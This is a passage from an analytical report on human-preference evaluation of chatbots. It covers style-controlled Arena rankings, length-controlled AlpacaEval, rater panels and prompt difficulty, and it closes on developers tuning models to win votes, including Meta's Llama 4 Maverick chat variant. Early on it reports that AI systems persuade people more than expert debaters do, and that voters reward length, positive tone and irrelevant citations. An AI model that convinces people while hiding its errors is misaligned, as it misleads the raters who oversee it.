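Subject knowledge helps people catch some errors more than others. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026), specialists judging answers in their own fields overlooked invented citations. The researchers suspected that the specialists didn't know models invent references and had too little time to look each one up.

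The Gemini study by Jain and colleagues is the most detailed test of tools. They built an AI fact-checker that searched the web and judged 87.7% of the sentences correctly, compared with 80.6% for the majority vote of human raters. But on the 280 sentences where the fact-checker was least confident, the human majority was more accurate, at 71.3% against 60.5%. Leaving only those sentences to people raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

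Jain and colleagues then gave the raters different amounts of help on these hard sentences. Raters relied too much on the assistant when it showed its verdict, explanation and confidence. They did better when it showed only search results and relevant quotations, and overall accuracy reached 91.3%. But as raters became more practised, the evidence stopped helping them, and the more directive kinds of help made them do worse.

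These results suggest that a preference study could raise its detection rate by giving raters time and evidence and not showing them a model's opinion of which answer is right. They don't show how much this would change a win rate, because Jain and colleagues measured verdicts on single sentences, not choices between whole answers.

The persuasiveness of recent models is also a reason to check whether their answers inform raters or merely convince them. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) found that AI systems changed people's views on policy more than champion debaters did. How strongly people felt that a persuader had lied or made things up had almost no correlation (0.05) with the share of its claims that were false.

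One way to test whether a model's explanations inform raters or only convince them is to show some raters an answer alone and others the same answer with the explanation. Raters who are informed should accept more of the right answers and fewer of the wrong ones, while raters who are only convinced will accept more of both. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) used this design with 19 undergraduates and 40 mathematics problems to find which model judges came closest to human judges. A preference study could add the same check with a small set of answers whose errors the organisers already know.

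## Statistical analyses of length and style in public votes

Bharadwaj and colleagues could measure the effect of padding because they added it themselves. On a public voting site, where nobody controls the answers, longer ones may win more often because voters like length or because better models happen to write more. Analysts try to separate the two explanations with a regression that includes both the models' strengths and the measured differences between the answers. They then estimate how people would have voted without those differences. Arena calls this style control.

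### Adding style to the Bradley-Terry formula

The plain Bradley-Terry formula predicts each vote from the difference between two models' scores. For LMSYS's *Does style matter?*, a study from August 2024, the analysts added four terms:

$$\ln\frac{P(A \text{ wins})}{P(B \text{ wins})} = (x_A - x_B) + \gamma_1 z_1 + \gamma_2 z_2 + \gamma_3 z_3 + \gamma_4 z_4$$

The left side is the log-odds that voters prefer model A's answer. Each $z$ measures how the two answers differ in one feature: length in tokens, number of headers, number of list elements or number of bold phrases. Each $\gamma$ is a style coefficient, the amount that a one-unit difference in that feature adds to the log-odds. The scores $x_A$ and $x_B$ now describe how the models compare when all four differences are zero.

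LMSYS calculated each $z$ by dividing the difference between the two answers' values for a feature by the sum of those values, then putting the results for all features on a common scale. The division matters because 20 extra tokens are hardly noticeable in a 500-token answer but double the length of a 20-token one.

Suppose models A and B meet in 1,000 votes without ties, and A usually writes more:

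| | Votes | Won by A | A's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's answer is longer | 800 | 480 | 60% |
| B's answer is longer | 200 | 80 | 40% |
| All votes | 1,000 | 560 | 56% |

Let $z$ be 1 when A's answer is longer and −1 when B's is. The formula then gives two equations, $(x_A - x_B) + \gamma = \ln(60/40) = 0.405$ and $(x_A - x_B) - \gamma = \ln(40/60) = -0.405$, which give $\gamma = 0.405$ and $x_A - x_B = 0$. With length held equal, A's win rate falls from 56% to 50%. The longer answer wins 60% of the time whichever model wrote it, and A wins more often overall only because it writes the longer answer more often.

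The analyst needs the 200 votes in which B wrote more. If A's answers had always been longer by the same amount, the analyst could not have told from the votes between A and B whether people preferred A or longer answers, and would have needed A's matches with other models. The method also assumes that a given difference in length has the same effect for every model and prompt.

### The August 2024 results

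Length had the largest coefficient, at 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headers and 0.019 for bold text. If one unit is a standard deviation, as is usual, an answer one unit longer than an equally good rival would win about 56% of votes, equivalent to a lead of 43 Elo points. When LMSYS left length out of the formula, the coefficient for lists rose to 0.111, presumably because long answers tend to contain more lists.

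The study began from a puzzle about two models. OpenAI's small GPT-4o-mini ranked surprisingly high, while Anthropic's Claude models ranked lower than many users expected. These are some of the ranks before and after the adjustment, with 1 as the best:

| Model | All prompts | Hard prompts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 → 11 | 4 → 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 → 18 | 5 → 13 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 → 4 | 2 → 1 |
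| Claude 3 Opus | 16 → 10 | 14 → 7 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 → 6 | 4 → 3 |

The top three models overall kept their places. Further down, several models shared each rank, so a few points could move a model many places. Although LMSYS wrote that Llama 3.1 405B, the open-weight model in this table, rose substantially, its overall rank did not change. The new order matched users' impressions of Claude better, but this only modestly supports the method, since those impressions were the reason for trying it.

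The adjusted ranking was optional at first. According to *RSI Arena* (2026), it has been the default on Arena's leaderboard since May 2025. Arena has since released its full ranking history, with and without style control, for its text, image-understanding, search and document leaderboards.

The length coefficient may differ elsewhere. *RSI Arena* also describes a separate voting study that used the same formula and estimated the coefficient at 0.169 and 0.394 in two stages of votes. Both estimates are imprecise, and their 95% intervals (−0.036 to 0.370 and 0.242 to 0.559) include LMSYS's 0.249. LMArena (2025) released 140,000 conversations with votes that July and found the main site's style coefficients fairly stable over time.

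### Length-controlled AlpacaEval

LMSYS took the idea from work on model judges. AlpacaEval is an automatic test in which a version of GPT-4 compares a model's answers to 805 instructions with those of a fixed opponent, the baseline. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, asked what a model's win rate would be if its answers were as long as the baseline's. They fitted this formula to the judge's decisions:

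$$\ln\frac{P(m \text{ wins})}{P(b \text{ wins})} = (\theta_m - \theta_b) + \phi_m \tanh\left(\frac{L_m - L_b}{\sigma}\right) + (\psi_m - \psi_b)\,h_x$$

$m$ is the model and $b$ the baseline. The first term is the general difference between them. In the second, $L$ is the length of each answer, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the length difference, and $\phi_m$ is the size of the length effect for that model. The tanh function levels off, so making a very long answer even longer has little further effect. The third term allows for some instructions being harder for the baseline, and $h_x$ is the difficulty of instruction $x$. To get the adjusted win rate, the researchers set the second term to zero and averaged the predictions over all the instructions.

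A further test measured how easily a developer could change the score by asking for longer answers. GPT-4 Turbo, which was also the baseline, won 22.9% of comparisons when told to be concise and 64.3% when told to give as much detail as possible. After adjustment for length, its win rate ranged from 41.9% to 51.6%.

The length adjustment mostly helped commercial models, which tended to give shorter answers. An older GPT-4 rose 20 places. The open models that fell the most had gone through preference training. Two assistants from the 2023 launch studies swapped places near the bottom of the table. OpenAssistant's Pythia-12B model rose from a win rate of 1.8% to 3.3%, while Guanaco 13B, whose answers were more than twice as long, fell from 3.5% to 3.0%. GPT-4 Turbo remained far ahead of both.

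The adjusted ranking also agreed better with Chatbot Arena's, with the rank correlation across 38 models rising from 0.94 to 0.98. Dubois and colleagues reported a p-value of 0.07, so the improvement could be chance. Arena's ranking was not yet adjusted for style, and its voters favoured longer answers too. The higher correlation therefore suggests that GPT-4 favoured length more than people did, but it doesn't show that the adjusted score was closer to capability.

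Dubois and colleagues exposed another weakness with a deliberate attack. They cut almost all of GPT-4's answers down to a few characters, keeping only those that were much better than the baseline's and about as long. The ordinary win rate was 3.7%, as expected when most answers are useless. A simple version of the length adjustment raised it to 25.9%, because the formula attributed the losses to shortness and predicted that longer answers would have won. The researchers reduced this to 12.2% by limiting how much the length term could explain.

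Even without such tricks, developers can influence the adjusted score. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) reports that one model's adjusted win rate varied from 23% to 29% when the researchers changed only the response length they asked for.

### Citations that do not support the text

*Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) collected about 12,000 votes in seven weeks on 13 models that search the web. Its regression also included the number of citations, which voters could see. The coefficient was 0.209 for citations and 0.334 for answer length. For simple factual questions, the length coefficient was only 0.156, so how much voters favoured long answers depended on the task.

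The researchers then checked whether the citations supported the text. For about 800 conversations, they had a language model split each answer into claims, read the cited pages and label each citation as supporting the claim, irrelevant to it or contradicting it. Supporting citations had a coefficient of 0.29 and irrelevant ones 0.27, so voters apparently gave irrelevant citations almost as much credit as supporting ones. Contradicting citations had no significant effect, but 800 conversations are too few to establish that voters ignored them.

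Miroyan and colleagues stressed that these are correlations. An answer with many irrelevant citations may also cover more material, and some voters may have found a loosely related page useful. But the result is consistent with the experiment by Ding and colleagues, in which even random citations raised trust.

In August 2025, Arena removed style control from the default ranking of its search models. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) explains that style affected votes on search answers differently from votes on ordinary chat, and that the team wanted to study the difference first. A style adjustment fitted to one kind of answer may therefore not suit another.

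### Tone and close matches

The four original features do not include tone. Chen, Chiang and Li (2025), in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, added the number of emojis and had a Gemini model label the tone of each chatbot's replies, from very negative to very positive. In Arena's new ranking, Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick fell, while the plainer Claude 3.7 rose. Very positive replies beat neutral ones in 64% of votes, and very negative replies beat neutral ones in 54%. The researchers attributed the second result to users who had asked the chatbot to insult them, in which case the tone was part of what the user asked for.

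If analysts test enough features, some will seem to matter by chance. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026), a study of votes from the French site Compar:IA, tested up to thirteen features at once and used a statistical correction for such chance results.

Two analyses show how well style explains Arena votes. In a blog post, Liu (2026) tried to predict the winners in LMArena's 140,000-vote release from eleven features, such as word count, bold text and hedging, without using the meaning of the answers. Given a random winning case and a random losing case, his formula ranked the winning one higher 65.6% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Most of the variation in votes remained unexplained. Some of it must come from differences in quality, but individual taste and careless voting would contribute too.

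Liu then looked only at pairs of models whose overall win rates were within five percentage points of each other. Style still predicted the winner 58.5% of the time, slightly better than chance, while overall win rates predicted it only 53% of the time. His conclusion that formatting decides the winner between evenly matched models is too strong. Accuracy of 58.5% leaves most of the outcome unexplained, and win rates were bound to predict little once he had selected pairs with similar ones. This selection also does not make the individual answers equally good, because two models can be equal overall while each writes its longer answers on the prompts it handles better.

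Caoui (2025), in *Estimating Consumer Preferences for LLMs*, analysed the votes the way economists analyse consumers' choices between products. He found that the quality voters perceived in a model was strongly associated with its benchmark performance. Voters' tastes differed mainly over style, such as readability, tone and formatting. Votes therefore carry information about capability, but a single ranking averages over people who want different kinds of answers.

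### Bias or part of the answer's quality

Some adjustments are uncontroversial. In May 2026, Arena began correcting for an advantage that the left-hand model had in one type of comparison, since an answer's position doesn't affect its quality. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) describes a ranking adjusted for loading time, length and formatting. Adjusting for length and formatting is less clear-cut because both can improve an answer. A longer answer can include a step that a shorter one omits, a warning or a second solution, and headings and lists can make instructions easier to follow.

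LMSYS acknowledged this problem and gave the example of a reasoning question. Working through the steps may make an answer both longer and more likely to be right. A little algebra shows what the adjustment then does. Suppose the log-odds of a vote depend on the difference in content $c$, the difference in length $z$, and the difference in tone $t$, which nobody measures:

$$\text{log-odds} = c + a z + b t$$

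The number $a$ is the voters' taste for length itself. If longer answers also tend to have better content, we can write $c = c_0 + k z$, where $k$ is the improvement that comes with each unit of length. Substituting gives

$$\text{log-odds} = c_0 + (a + k)\,z + b t$$

The votes determine only the sum $a + k$. Setting $z$ to zero removes voters' taste for length, as intended, but it also removes $kz$, which is real quality. Any part of the effect of tone, $bt$, that is unrelated to length stays in the score. In the example with 1,000 votes, the coefficient of 0.405 could be pure bias, or A could be writing more because it covers more of what people asked, and the votes would be the same in either case.

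Experiments can help separate $a$ from $k$. The people in Bharadwaj and colleagues' study did not prefer padded answers to ones that made the same points more briefly. This suggests that much of the length coefficient in human votes reflects extra content rather than a liking for length. But Wu and Aji's crowd workers preferred long answers with major errors to short correct ones, so voters may also reward incorrect content. LMSYS said in 2024 that it hoped to run randomized trials on length and formatting.

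There is still a good case for adjusting. GPT-4 Turbo's win rate on AlpacaEval rose by 41 points when its instructions changed from "be concise" to "be detailed", although its knowledge stayed the same. A comparison of models shouldn't depend so heavily on a setting that any user can change with one sentence. Someone who will read the answers as they come may prefer the unadjusted ranking, because presentation is part of what they get, while the adjusted ranking is more relevant to someone who plans to specify the length and format. LMSYS itself noted that deciding which features count as confounders, and so need removing, is partly a matter of interpretation.

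### What an adjusted score measures

An adjusted score estimates how often a site's voters, on prompts like theirs, would prefer one model's answer to another's if both had the same length and amount of formatting. The score is a prediction because the models mostly did not write such answers. When GPT-4 Turbo wrote concise answers, they had an adjusted win rate of 41.9% against its standard answers. A perfect adjustment would have given 50% if the content had been equally good. The concise answers may have left out useful material, or the formula may have corrected too little for length.

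Adjusting for length and formatting is a useful check when an open assistant matches a commercial model in the votes. If the open model then falls well behind, its presentation may have produced the tie, though the adjustment may also have removed credit for useful detail. If it stays level, length and formatting are a less likely explanation, but tone, easy prompts and unnoticed errors could still account for the result.

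Unnoticed errors are the most serious of these. In the earlier example of raters who notice only a fifth of errors and otherwise tend to prefer the open assistant's presentation, perfect style control would lower its win rate from 56% to 47%. That is still 12 points above the 35% it would get from raters who noticed every error. No adjustment for style can remove this gap, because the votes contain no information about errors that the voters didn't notice.

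## Surveys and panels: how the choice of raters and prompts changes the result

Other raters might have noticed those errors, and other prompts might have produced more of them. A win rate measures what particular people preferred on particular prompts, so it can change with the raters or the prompts even if both models stay the same.

### Four sources of raters

A project's own supporters are the easiest raters to recruit, and OpenAssistant's developers relied largely on theirs. This suggests that the raters were sympathetic to the project, but it doesn't indicate how old they were, where they lived or what they knew.

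Crowd workers are paid to rate and have no stake in which assistant wins. The 2023 studies that used Mechanical Turk report little about their workers beyond pay or country. Few crowd workers are specialists, and those paid by the task earn more by voting quickly.

Arena's voters are self-selected and anonymous. Their age and sex are unknown, and Chiang and colleagues could only guess that most were hobbyists and researchers who wanted to try the latest models. LMSYS's *What's up with Llama 3?* (2024) counted 316,372 voters and 749,205 votes. The median voter had voted once and the most active 591 times. Frequent voters had little effect on the win rate of Llama 3 70B, an open assistant, which rose only from 54.1% to 54.3% when every voter was given equal weight.

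The organisers of a sampled panel first decide whose preferences they want to measure. They then recruit to quotas or give more weight to votes from underrepresented groups. This costs more, but they can at least say whose preferences the win rate describes.

### Arena's visitors and the fact-checkers

Chiang and colleagues checked the quality of their visitors' votes. They took 160 random comparisons of GPT-4 Turbo with either the open assistant Llama 2 13B or GPT-3.5 Turbo, and had experts judge the same answers without knowing which model wrote them. The experts were Berkeley graduate students who looked up facts with a search engine and spent three to five minutes on each pair.

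| GPT-4 Turbo's opponent | Visitors' agreement with each expert | Agreement between experts | GPT-4 Turbo's win rate, visitors | GPT-4 Turbo's win rate, each expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | 72.8%, 77.8% | 89.8% | 81.2% | 89.4%, 86.9% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 73.8%, 83.1% | 79.4% | 76.3% | 82.5%, 89.4% |

Chiang and colleagues took these agreement rates as support for the quality of the votes, but two people who usually pick the same model will often agree by chance. Ignoring ties, if one person picks GPT-4 Turbo at random 81.2% of the time and another does so 89.4% of the time, they will agree on 74.6% of pairs. The visitors and the first expert agreed on 72.8% of the Llama 2 pairs, which is no better than chance. In the other three comparisons between visitors and an expert, agreement was about 5 to 12 points above chance. The two experts' agreement with each other was 11 points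 above chance on the Llama 2 pairs and only 4 points above on the others.

Visitors and experts both put GPT-4 Turbo ahead of Llama 2 13B, but the visitors saw a smaller gap. They gave Llama 2 13B a win rate of 18.8%, against 10.6% and 13.1% from the experts. On the Elo scale, Llama 2 13B trails by about 250 points in the visitors' ratings and 350 in the experts'. Chiang and colleagues attributed most of the visitors' extra disagreement to mistakes and overlooked factual errors. The study compared clearly unequal models, so it doesn't show how much visitors and experts would agree about evenly matched ones.

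### Three larger rater pools

Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, recruited people from many countries through Prolific, a company that sells access to paid study participants. Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026), all Prolific employees, ran the much larger HUMAINE study, described in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*. They sampled American and British adults and weighted the results to census data. In *SEAL Showdown* (2025), Scale AI instead drew its raters from the users of a chat application that it provides to its contributors. The application sometimes offers users a blind comparison mid-conversation, which they can decline.

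| | PRISM | HUMAINE | SEAL Showdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample | 1,500 people, 21 models | 23,404 people, 28 models | 13 models |
| Country | Born in 75 countries | US and UK | 32% Asia, 25% North America, 20% Europe |
| Age | Matched to the census in the US and UK | Quotas for 18–34, 35–54 and 55 or over | Median 31; 7% aged 55 or over |
| Sex | Balanced where possible | No quota | Not reported |
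| Education | More educated than average | No quota | 89% college or above |
| Reward | £9 an hour | £9 an hour | Free use of leading models |

Prolific and Scale both sell human ratings to AI developers, so they gain if developers come to distrust free public votes. This makes open data more valuable, though it is no reason to dismiss their results. Prolific has published its HUMAINE data, while Scale keeps the votes behind its ranking private.

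### Country and topic in PRISM

Each PRISM participant had six conversations: two about anything they liked, two about their values and two about something controversial. Participants scored up to four answers at a time, and the models had instructions to stay within 50 words, which removed most of the effect of length on the scores.

Rankings changed with geography. Google's PaLM 2 ranked four places lower among Americans than it did overall, Llama 7B ranked seven places lower in Asia, and Mistral 7B ranked seven places higher in Africa. Rankings also changed with the topic. Zephyr 7B, a small open assistant, ranked high on controversial prompts but not when people chose the topic freely, while the reverse was true of Claude 2. Samples of 100 people were too small to show which of the top ten models was best.

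Kirk and colleagues then applied their ranking method to Arena's votes. OpenAI's models had done significantly worse with PRISM's more carefully sampled panel than with Arena's hobbyists, while small open models such as Zephyr 7B had done significantly better. The researchers suggested that differences in topics, participants or incentives might explain this. Refusals also lowered scores, as they had in the OpenAssistant study. A panel that mostly discusses questions with no answer key, such as those about abortion, suits PRISM's aim of studying values and disagreement, but it is a poor test of capability however well it matches the census.

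Even the model that Americans chose most often was their favourite of the four on screen only 45% of the time.

### Age in HUMAINE

HUMAINE's participants picked a topic, sent at least three messages to a pair of models and judged which was better overall and on four narrower qualities. Their preferences differed most by age. A model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Mistral's Magistral Medium ranked first among Americans and second among Britons aged 18–34, but fifth among Americans and tenth among Britons aged 55 or over. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which ranked first overall, did best with older people.

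Some of this movement must be chance, because many of the lower-ranked models were statistically indistinguishable. But the groups contributed similar numbers of comparisons, so chance should have moved the ranks about as much for ethnicity as for age. The extra movement for age is therefore probably real. Rankings for small groups deserve more caution. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026), which used a later release of the data to compare 15 models, lists only 1,392 votes for the smallest ethnic group, or about 13 for each possible pair of models.

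DeepSeek-V3-0324, an open-weight model, came second overall, clearly behind Gemini 2.5 Pro but ahead of Grok 4. It ranked first for communication style. Its developer could have cited a large, census-weighted panel as evidence that it beat every commercial model in the study except Gemini 2.5 Pro, even though it ranked fifth for task performance and reasoning.

People often picked an overall winner even when they saw no difference in task performance. In the youngest group, 32% of comparisons were ties on task performance but only 9.7% were ties overall. In the oldest group, the figures were 39% and 12.5%. People therefore chose a winner on other grounds in at least 22% of comparisons in the youngest group and 26% in the oldest. For trust, ethics and safety, 65% of all comparisons were ties, and Petrova and colleagues suspected that ordinary conversations seldom bring out differences in these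 qualities.

### Education and profession in SEAL Showdown

Scale AI describes its users in detail but gives no separate rankings by age, country, education or language, so the report cannot show whether any of these affected the rankings. Its claim that more than half hold "an advanced or professional degree" is doubtful because the "professional" category includes people with a bachelor's degree who work in a professional field.

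A later analysis of 108,176 Showdown prompts, *How Profession Shapes LLM Usage* (Gu, Jeong and colleagues, 2026), split the votes by occupation, using job titles from users' résumés. Knowing a voter's profession significantly improved predictions of the vote, even after accounting for the prompt's topic. In 32,535 coding comparisons, software engineers rated all four Claude 4.5 models higher than other users did. The engineers may have been better judges of code, but they had also written different prompts.

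### Specialists and lay raters on the same answers

To isolate the effect of expertise, researchers need raters with different levels of expertise to judge the same answers. *Human vs. artificial intelligence*, a study of drug advice, did this with evaluators at three levels of experience. The beginner preferred the physicians' answers to ChatGPT's in 69 of 70 cases, the advanced evaluator in 68 and the expert in all 70. They disagreed more about factual errors, which the beginner found in 32 of ChatGPT's answers, the advanced evaluator in 23 and the expert in 39.

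When one side is much better, people who notice different errors can still vote the same way. Agreement about the winner is therefore weak evidence that beginners catch the same errors as experts, and the difference would matter more if the two sides were closer in quality. People without medical training may also want something different from an answer than experts do. In *Physician vs. AI-generated messages in urology*, non-medical volunteers ranked chatbots' messages above those of four urologists. The questions and chatbots differed from those in the drug study, so the two results don't contradict each other.

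Lay raters also disagree with one another more than experts do, and averaging can remove some of that noise. In *What Users Cannot See* (2026), experts and lay people rated how much a model's emotional support soothed the user, reframed the problem or endorsed what the user said. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, pairs of experts scored 0.80, 0.69 and 0.40 on these qualities, while lay raters scored 0.27, 0.26 and 0.08 on a similar measure. The average lay ratings were much better than individual ones, agreeing with the expert average at 0.53, 0.51 and 0.41.

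Averaging ratings does not remove a tendency that the raters share. In *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025), crowd workers gave higher average ratings than trained experts on 18 of 21 components of empathy. Such generosity cancels out in a pairwise comparison if it helps both answers equally, but not if one model is better at sounding kind. Crowd workers and experts can also be judging different things. In the ratings of summaries examined in *Rating Roulette* (2025), crowd workers had agreement scores of 0.48–0.51 with each other on every quality, but 0.247 or lower with experts.

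### Researchers judging scientific answers

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built *SciArena*, a site where people vote on answers to questions about scientific literature. The first 102 voters had each published at least two peer-reviewed papers and received an hour of training. When a second researcher from a closely related field judged the same answers, they agreed with the first 82% of the time. Researchers who judged a pair of answers again at least two weeks later gave the same verdict 94% of the time.

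Presentation seems to have influenced these voters less than it influences the public. The coefficients for answer length and number of citations were 0.141 and 0.039, compared with 0.334 and 0.209 among Search Arena's general voters. Supporting citations helped an answer (0.155), while irrelevant or contradicting ones hurt it (−0.154). Search Arena's voters had rewarded irrelevant citations almost as much as supporting ones.

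Expertise is a likely reason, but SciArena also removes formatting and gives both models the same retrieved passages, and no lay raters judged its answers for comparison. Expertise is also narrow. When three of the researchers reviewed 150 votes from the wider scientific community, they couldn't assess 17 because they didn't know the subject. They judged 12 of the other 133 votes wrong.

In January 2026, the highest-rated open-weight model on SciArena was a version of DeepSeek-R1. It ranked tenth, 110 points behind OpenAI's o3, which corresponds to an expected win rate of about 35% against o3.

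Arena's expert ranking counts only the hardest prompts from expert users. In LMArena's *Studying the Frontier*, Grok 4.1 led Claude Opus 4.5 by 1465 to 1460 on general prompts but trailed it by 1440 to 1545 on expert ones. Opus's expected win rate against Grok therefore rises from 49% to 65%. Google's open Gemma models also lost an average of 48 points on expert prompts, although Alibaba's Qwen3 family, which includes many open models, gained ground. Both the voters and the prompts changed, so the harder prompts may have affected the scores as much as the expert voters did.

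### Prompts as a second sample

Llama 3 70B's results on Arena show how much the prompts can matter. Soon after its release in April 2024, it had win rates between 47.7% and 51.3% against five leading commercial models. Overall, it won 49.6% of the 5,615 comparisons that weren't ties.

LMSYS then had a language model score the difficulty of the prompts on seven criteria, such as whether they required domain knowledge, problem-solving or a specific output. As prompts met more of the criteria, Llama 3's win rate against the top three models fell from the high 50s to the low 40s. On open-ended creative prompts it won around 60%. The near tie averaged together requests on which people preferred Llama 3 and harder ones on which they preferred its rivals. Li, Chiang and Dunlap (2024) found in *Introducing Hard Prompts Category in Chatbot Arena* that a smaller version, Llama 3 8B, scored about the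 same as the original GPT-4 on English prompts in general but fell well behind it on hard ones.

Li and colleagues examined a million Arena prompts and counted about 20% as hard, meaning they met at least six criteria. A request for a home-made hydroponic solution with exact amounts of each nutrient met six, "what is cake" met one, and "hello" met none. Greetings were so common that they removed some copies of the most repeated prompts, which eliminated 8.6% of the votes. LMArena reported that about a third of prompts were hard by mid-2025, but by then it had changed the model that labels them.

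People also ask odd things on a site meant for testing models. Dunlap, Lu and colleagues found in *How Many User Prompts are New?* that visitors liked to try known trick questions, such as how many times the letter r appears in "strawberry", especially when a new model came out. But about three quarters of each day's prompts were unlike any from earlier days, and fewer than 1% appeared in popular benchmarks, so a developer can't easily prepare for most prompts.

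Raters in the other pools also asked mostly easy questions. In HUMAINE, participants sought information in 71.5% of conversations and technical help in 2.4%, and a model judge rated 92.6% of all conversations as having achieved their purpose. Most Showdown prompts needed no more than a high-school or undergraduate education. Claude models with extended thinking beat the versions without it on difficult prompts there, but Scale AI found such prompts too rare to give them an advantage in the overall ranking.

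### A worked example with easy and hard prompts

If both models answer a prompt well, raters can't choose between them on correctness. Some raters will declare a tie and the rest will vote by taste, which splits the votes evenly unless one model has the more popular style.

Suppose raters compare an open assistant with a commercial model on 800 easy prompts and 200 hard ones. They declare ties on 40% of the easy prompts and 20% of the hard ones. When they choose a winner, they split evenly on the easy prompts but prefer the commercial model 70% of the time on the hard ones.

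| Prompts | Ties | Open assistant wins | Commercial model wins | Open assistant's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800 easy | 320 | 240 | 240 | 50% |
| 200 hard | 40 | 48 | 112 | 30% |
| All 1,000 | 360 | 288 | 352 | 45% |

If $h$ is the share of non-tied votes that come from hard prompts and $w$ is the open assistant's win rate on those prompts, then

$$\text{win rate} = 50\% - h\,(50\% - w)$$

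Here $h$ is 160/640, or 25%, so the 20-point deficit on hard prompts shrinks to 5 points in the total. Detecting a deficit a quarter as large takes about sixteen times as many votes. A slight preference for the open assistant's style could also hide the deficit. If the assistant won 272 of the 480 decided votes on easy prompts instead of 240, the overall result would be a tie.

The deficit can be larger than in this example. Chiang and colleagues had a model judge compare GPT-4 with Llama 2 70B on 30 prompts from each of several topics. GPT-4 won 96.7% on programming games in Python and 53.3% on film recommendations. Reporting results separately for each topic or difficulty level avoids mixing them. In *Prompt-to-Leaderboard*, Frick et al. trained a model to predict a separate ranking for each prompt, and these rankings described Arena's votes better than a single average ranking.

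### What a better panel can fix

Quotas and weights correct for having too many raters of one kind. Suppose an open assistant wins 54% of votes from people under 35 and 46% from everyone else. It will win 52.4% of votes in a pool where 80% of raters are under 35, but 48.4% in a panel that matches a population with 30% under 35. The correction reverses the result, which matters to a company choosing an assistant for the general public. Sampling also keeps a project's supporters from dominating the vote.

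A weighted average of win rates from different groups of raters lies between the lowest and highest group rates. If people who caught every error would give the assistant a 35% win rate, no weighting of groups at 46% and 54% will produce that number. A representative sample of the public knows no more about pharmacology or Python than the public does, and if its members choose their own topics, they will mostly ask questions that both models can answer. Specialists with time to check can catch more of the errors in their own fields, but they still need prompts hard enough for the two models to differ.

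## Rankings by vote when developers optimise for them

Expert raters and hard prompts are less useful if developers shape a model to please whoever judges it. Developers have a motive to do this, because a high rank on Arena attracts press coverage, and they can learn what voters like from past votes. A model's win rate may then rise because it appeals more to voters, even if it can do nothing new. This would be an example of Goodhart's law, that a measure gets worse once people aim for it.

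### Two versions of Llama 4 Maverick

On 5 April 2025, Meta released the weights of Llama 4 Maverick. In its launch post, Meta advertised a score of 1417 on Arena (then LMArena) for an "experimental chat version", which ranked second, just behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and above OpenAI's GPT-4o.

The model with that score was not the one people could download. The Verge's *Meta got caught gaming AI benchmarks* (2025) reported that Meta's small print described the Arena entry as "optimized for conversationality". Testers had noticed that Maverick behaved very differently on Arena than elsewhere, even with Meta's recommended system prompt. In Interconnects' *Llama 4*, Lambert criticised Meta for not releasing the model behind its main result.

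Within days, LMArena said Meta "should have made it clearer" that it had customised the model for human preference (statement quoted in Willison, 8 April 2025). LMArena also published more than 2,000 of the comparisons and promised to add the released weights to the ranking and update its policy. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) described the experimental version's answers as consistently longer and more formatted, with frequent emoticons. With style control applied, that version fell from second place to fifth. By 12 April, the released version ranked 32nd.

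A Meta spokesperson told The Verge that the company experiments with "all types of custom variants" and that this one "also performs well on LMArena". Meta denied a separate rumour that it had trained on test questions, and blamed uneven quality on services that were still setting up the model. The Verge noted that LMArena's rules did not explicitly forbid what Meta had done.

The released version did better on standard tests than 32nd place suggests. Artificial Analysis, which combines seven tests into one index, gave it 49 points, close to GPT-4o's 50 and ahead of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick* places it 15th of the 101 models Epoch tracked at the time. Maverick was much weaker on long texts. When Fiction.live asked questions about stories of 120,000 tokens, it answered 28.1% correctly, compared with 90.6% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The Decoder cautioned that very small score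 differences separated many models on Arena.

Outsiders could not download the experimental version and run the same tests on it, so public evidence doesn't show whether chat tuning changed its capability. Willison told The Verge that its Arena score was "completely worthless to me" because he couldn't use the model that had received it.

### Twenty-seven private variants

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) investigated how developers tested models on Arena before release. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which has open-weight models in the ranking. They began the study after noticing that one of these models appeared less often than commercial models. Between January and March 2025, they collected 5,864 comparisons from the site and asked the anonymous models who had trained them.

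"The Leaderboard Illusion" attributed 27 unreleased variants to Meta, ten to Google, seven to Amazon and none to academic labs. Meta had another 16 on the separate ranking for image understanding. These counts are approximate because they rely on the models' answers about who made them, which can be wrong. The period included the weeks before Llama 4's launch, when Meta had more to test than usual.

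A developer that tests many variants can release the one with the best score and keep the other scores private. Singh and colleagues called this an unstated policy that favoured a few companies. LMArena replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that its rules for testing unreleased models had been public since March 2024, that any developer could submit as many variants as the site had capacity for, and that it had helped Cohere test nine models that year.

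Willison (2024) quoted the rule allowing anonymous tests in April 2024, so the practice was not secret. But LMArena promised that a future policy would explicitly allow developers to test several variants, which suggests that the existing one had not made this clear. Such tests were common. LMArena's *Celebrating Community Impact* reports more than 300 of them, alongside more than 400 public models.

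### The best of 27 equal models

Choosing the best score raises it even if all the variants are equally good. Suppose a developer enters $N$ copies of one model, whose true score is $\mu$. Each copy's measured score will be a little too high or too low by chance. If these errors follow a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, the highest score will on average be

$$E[\text{best score}] = \mu + c_N\,\sigma$$

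The factor $c_N$ is 0.56 for two copies, 1.54 for ten, 2.00 for 27 and 2.25 for 50. With 27 copies, the developer can therefore expect a score two standard deviations too high.

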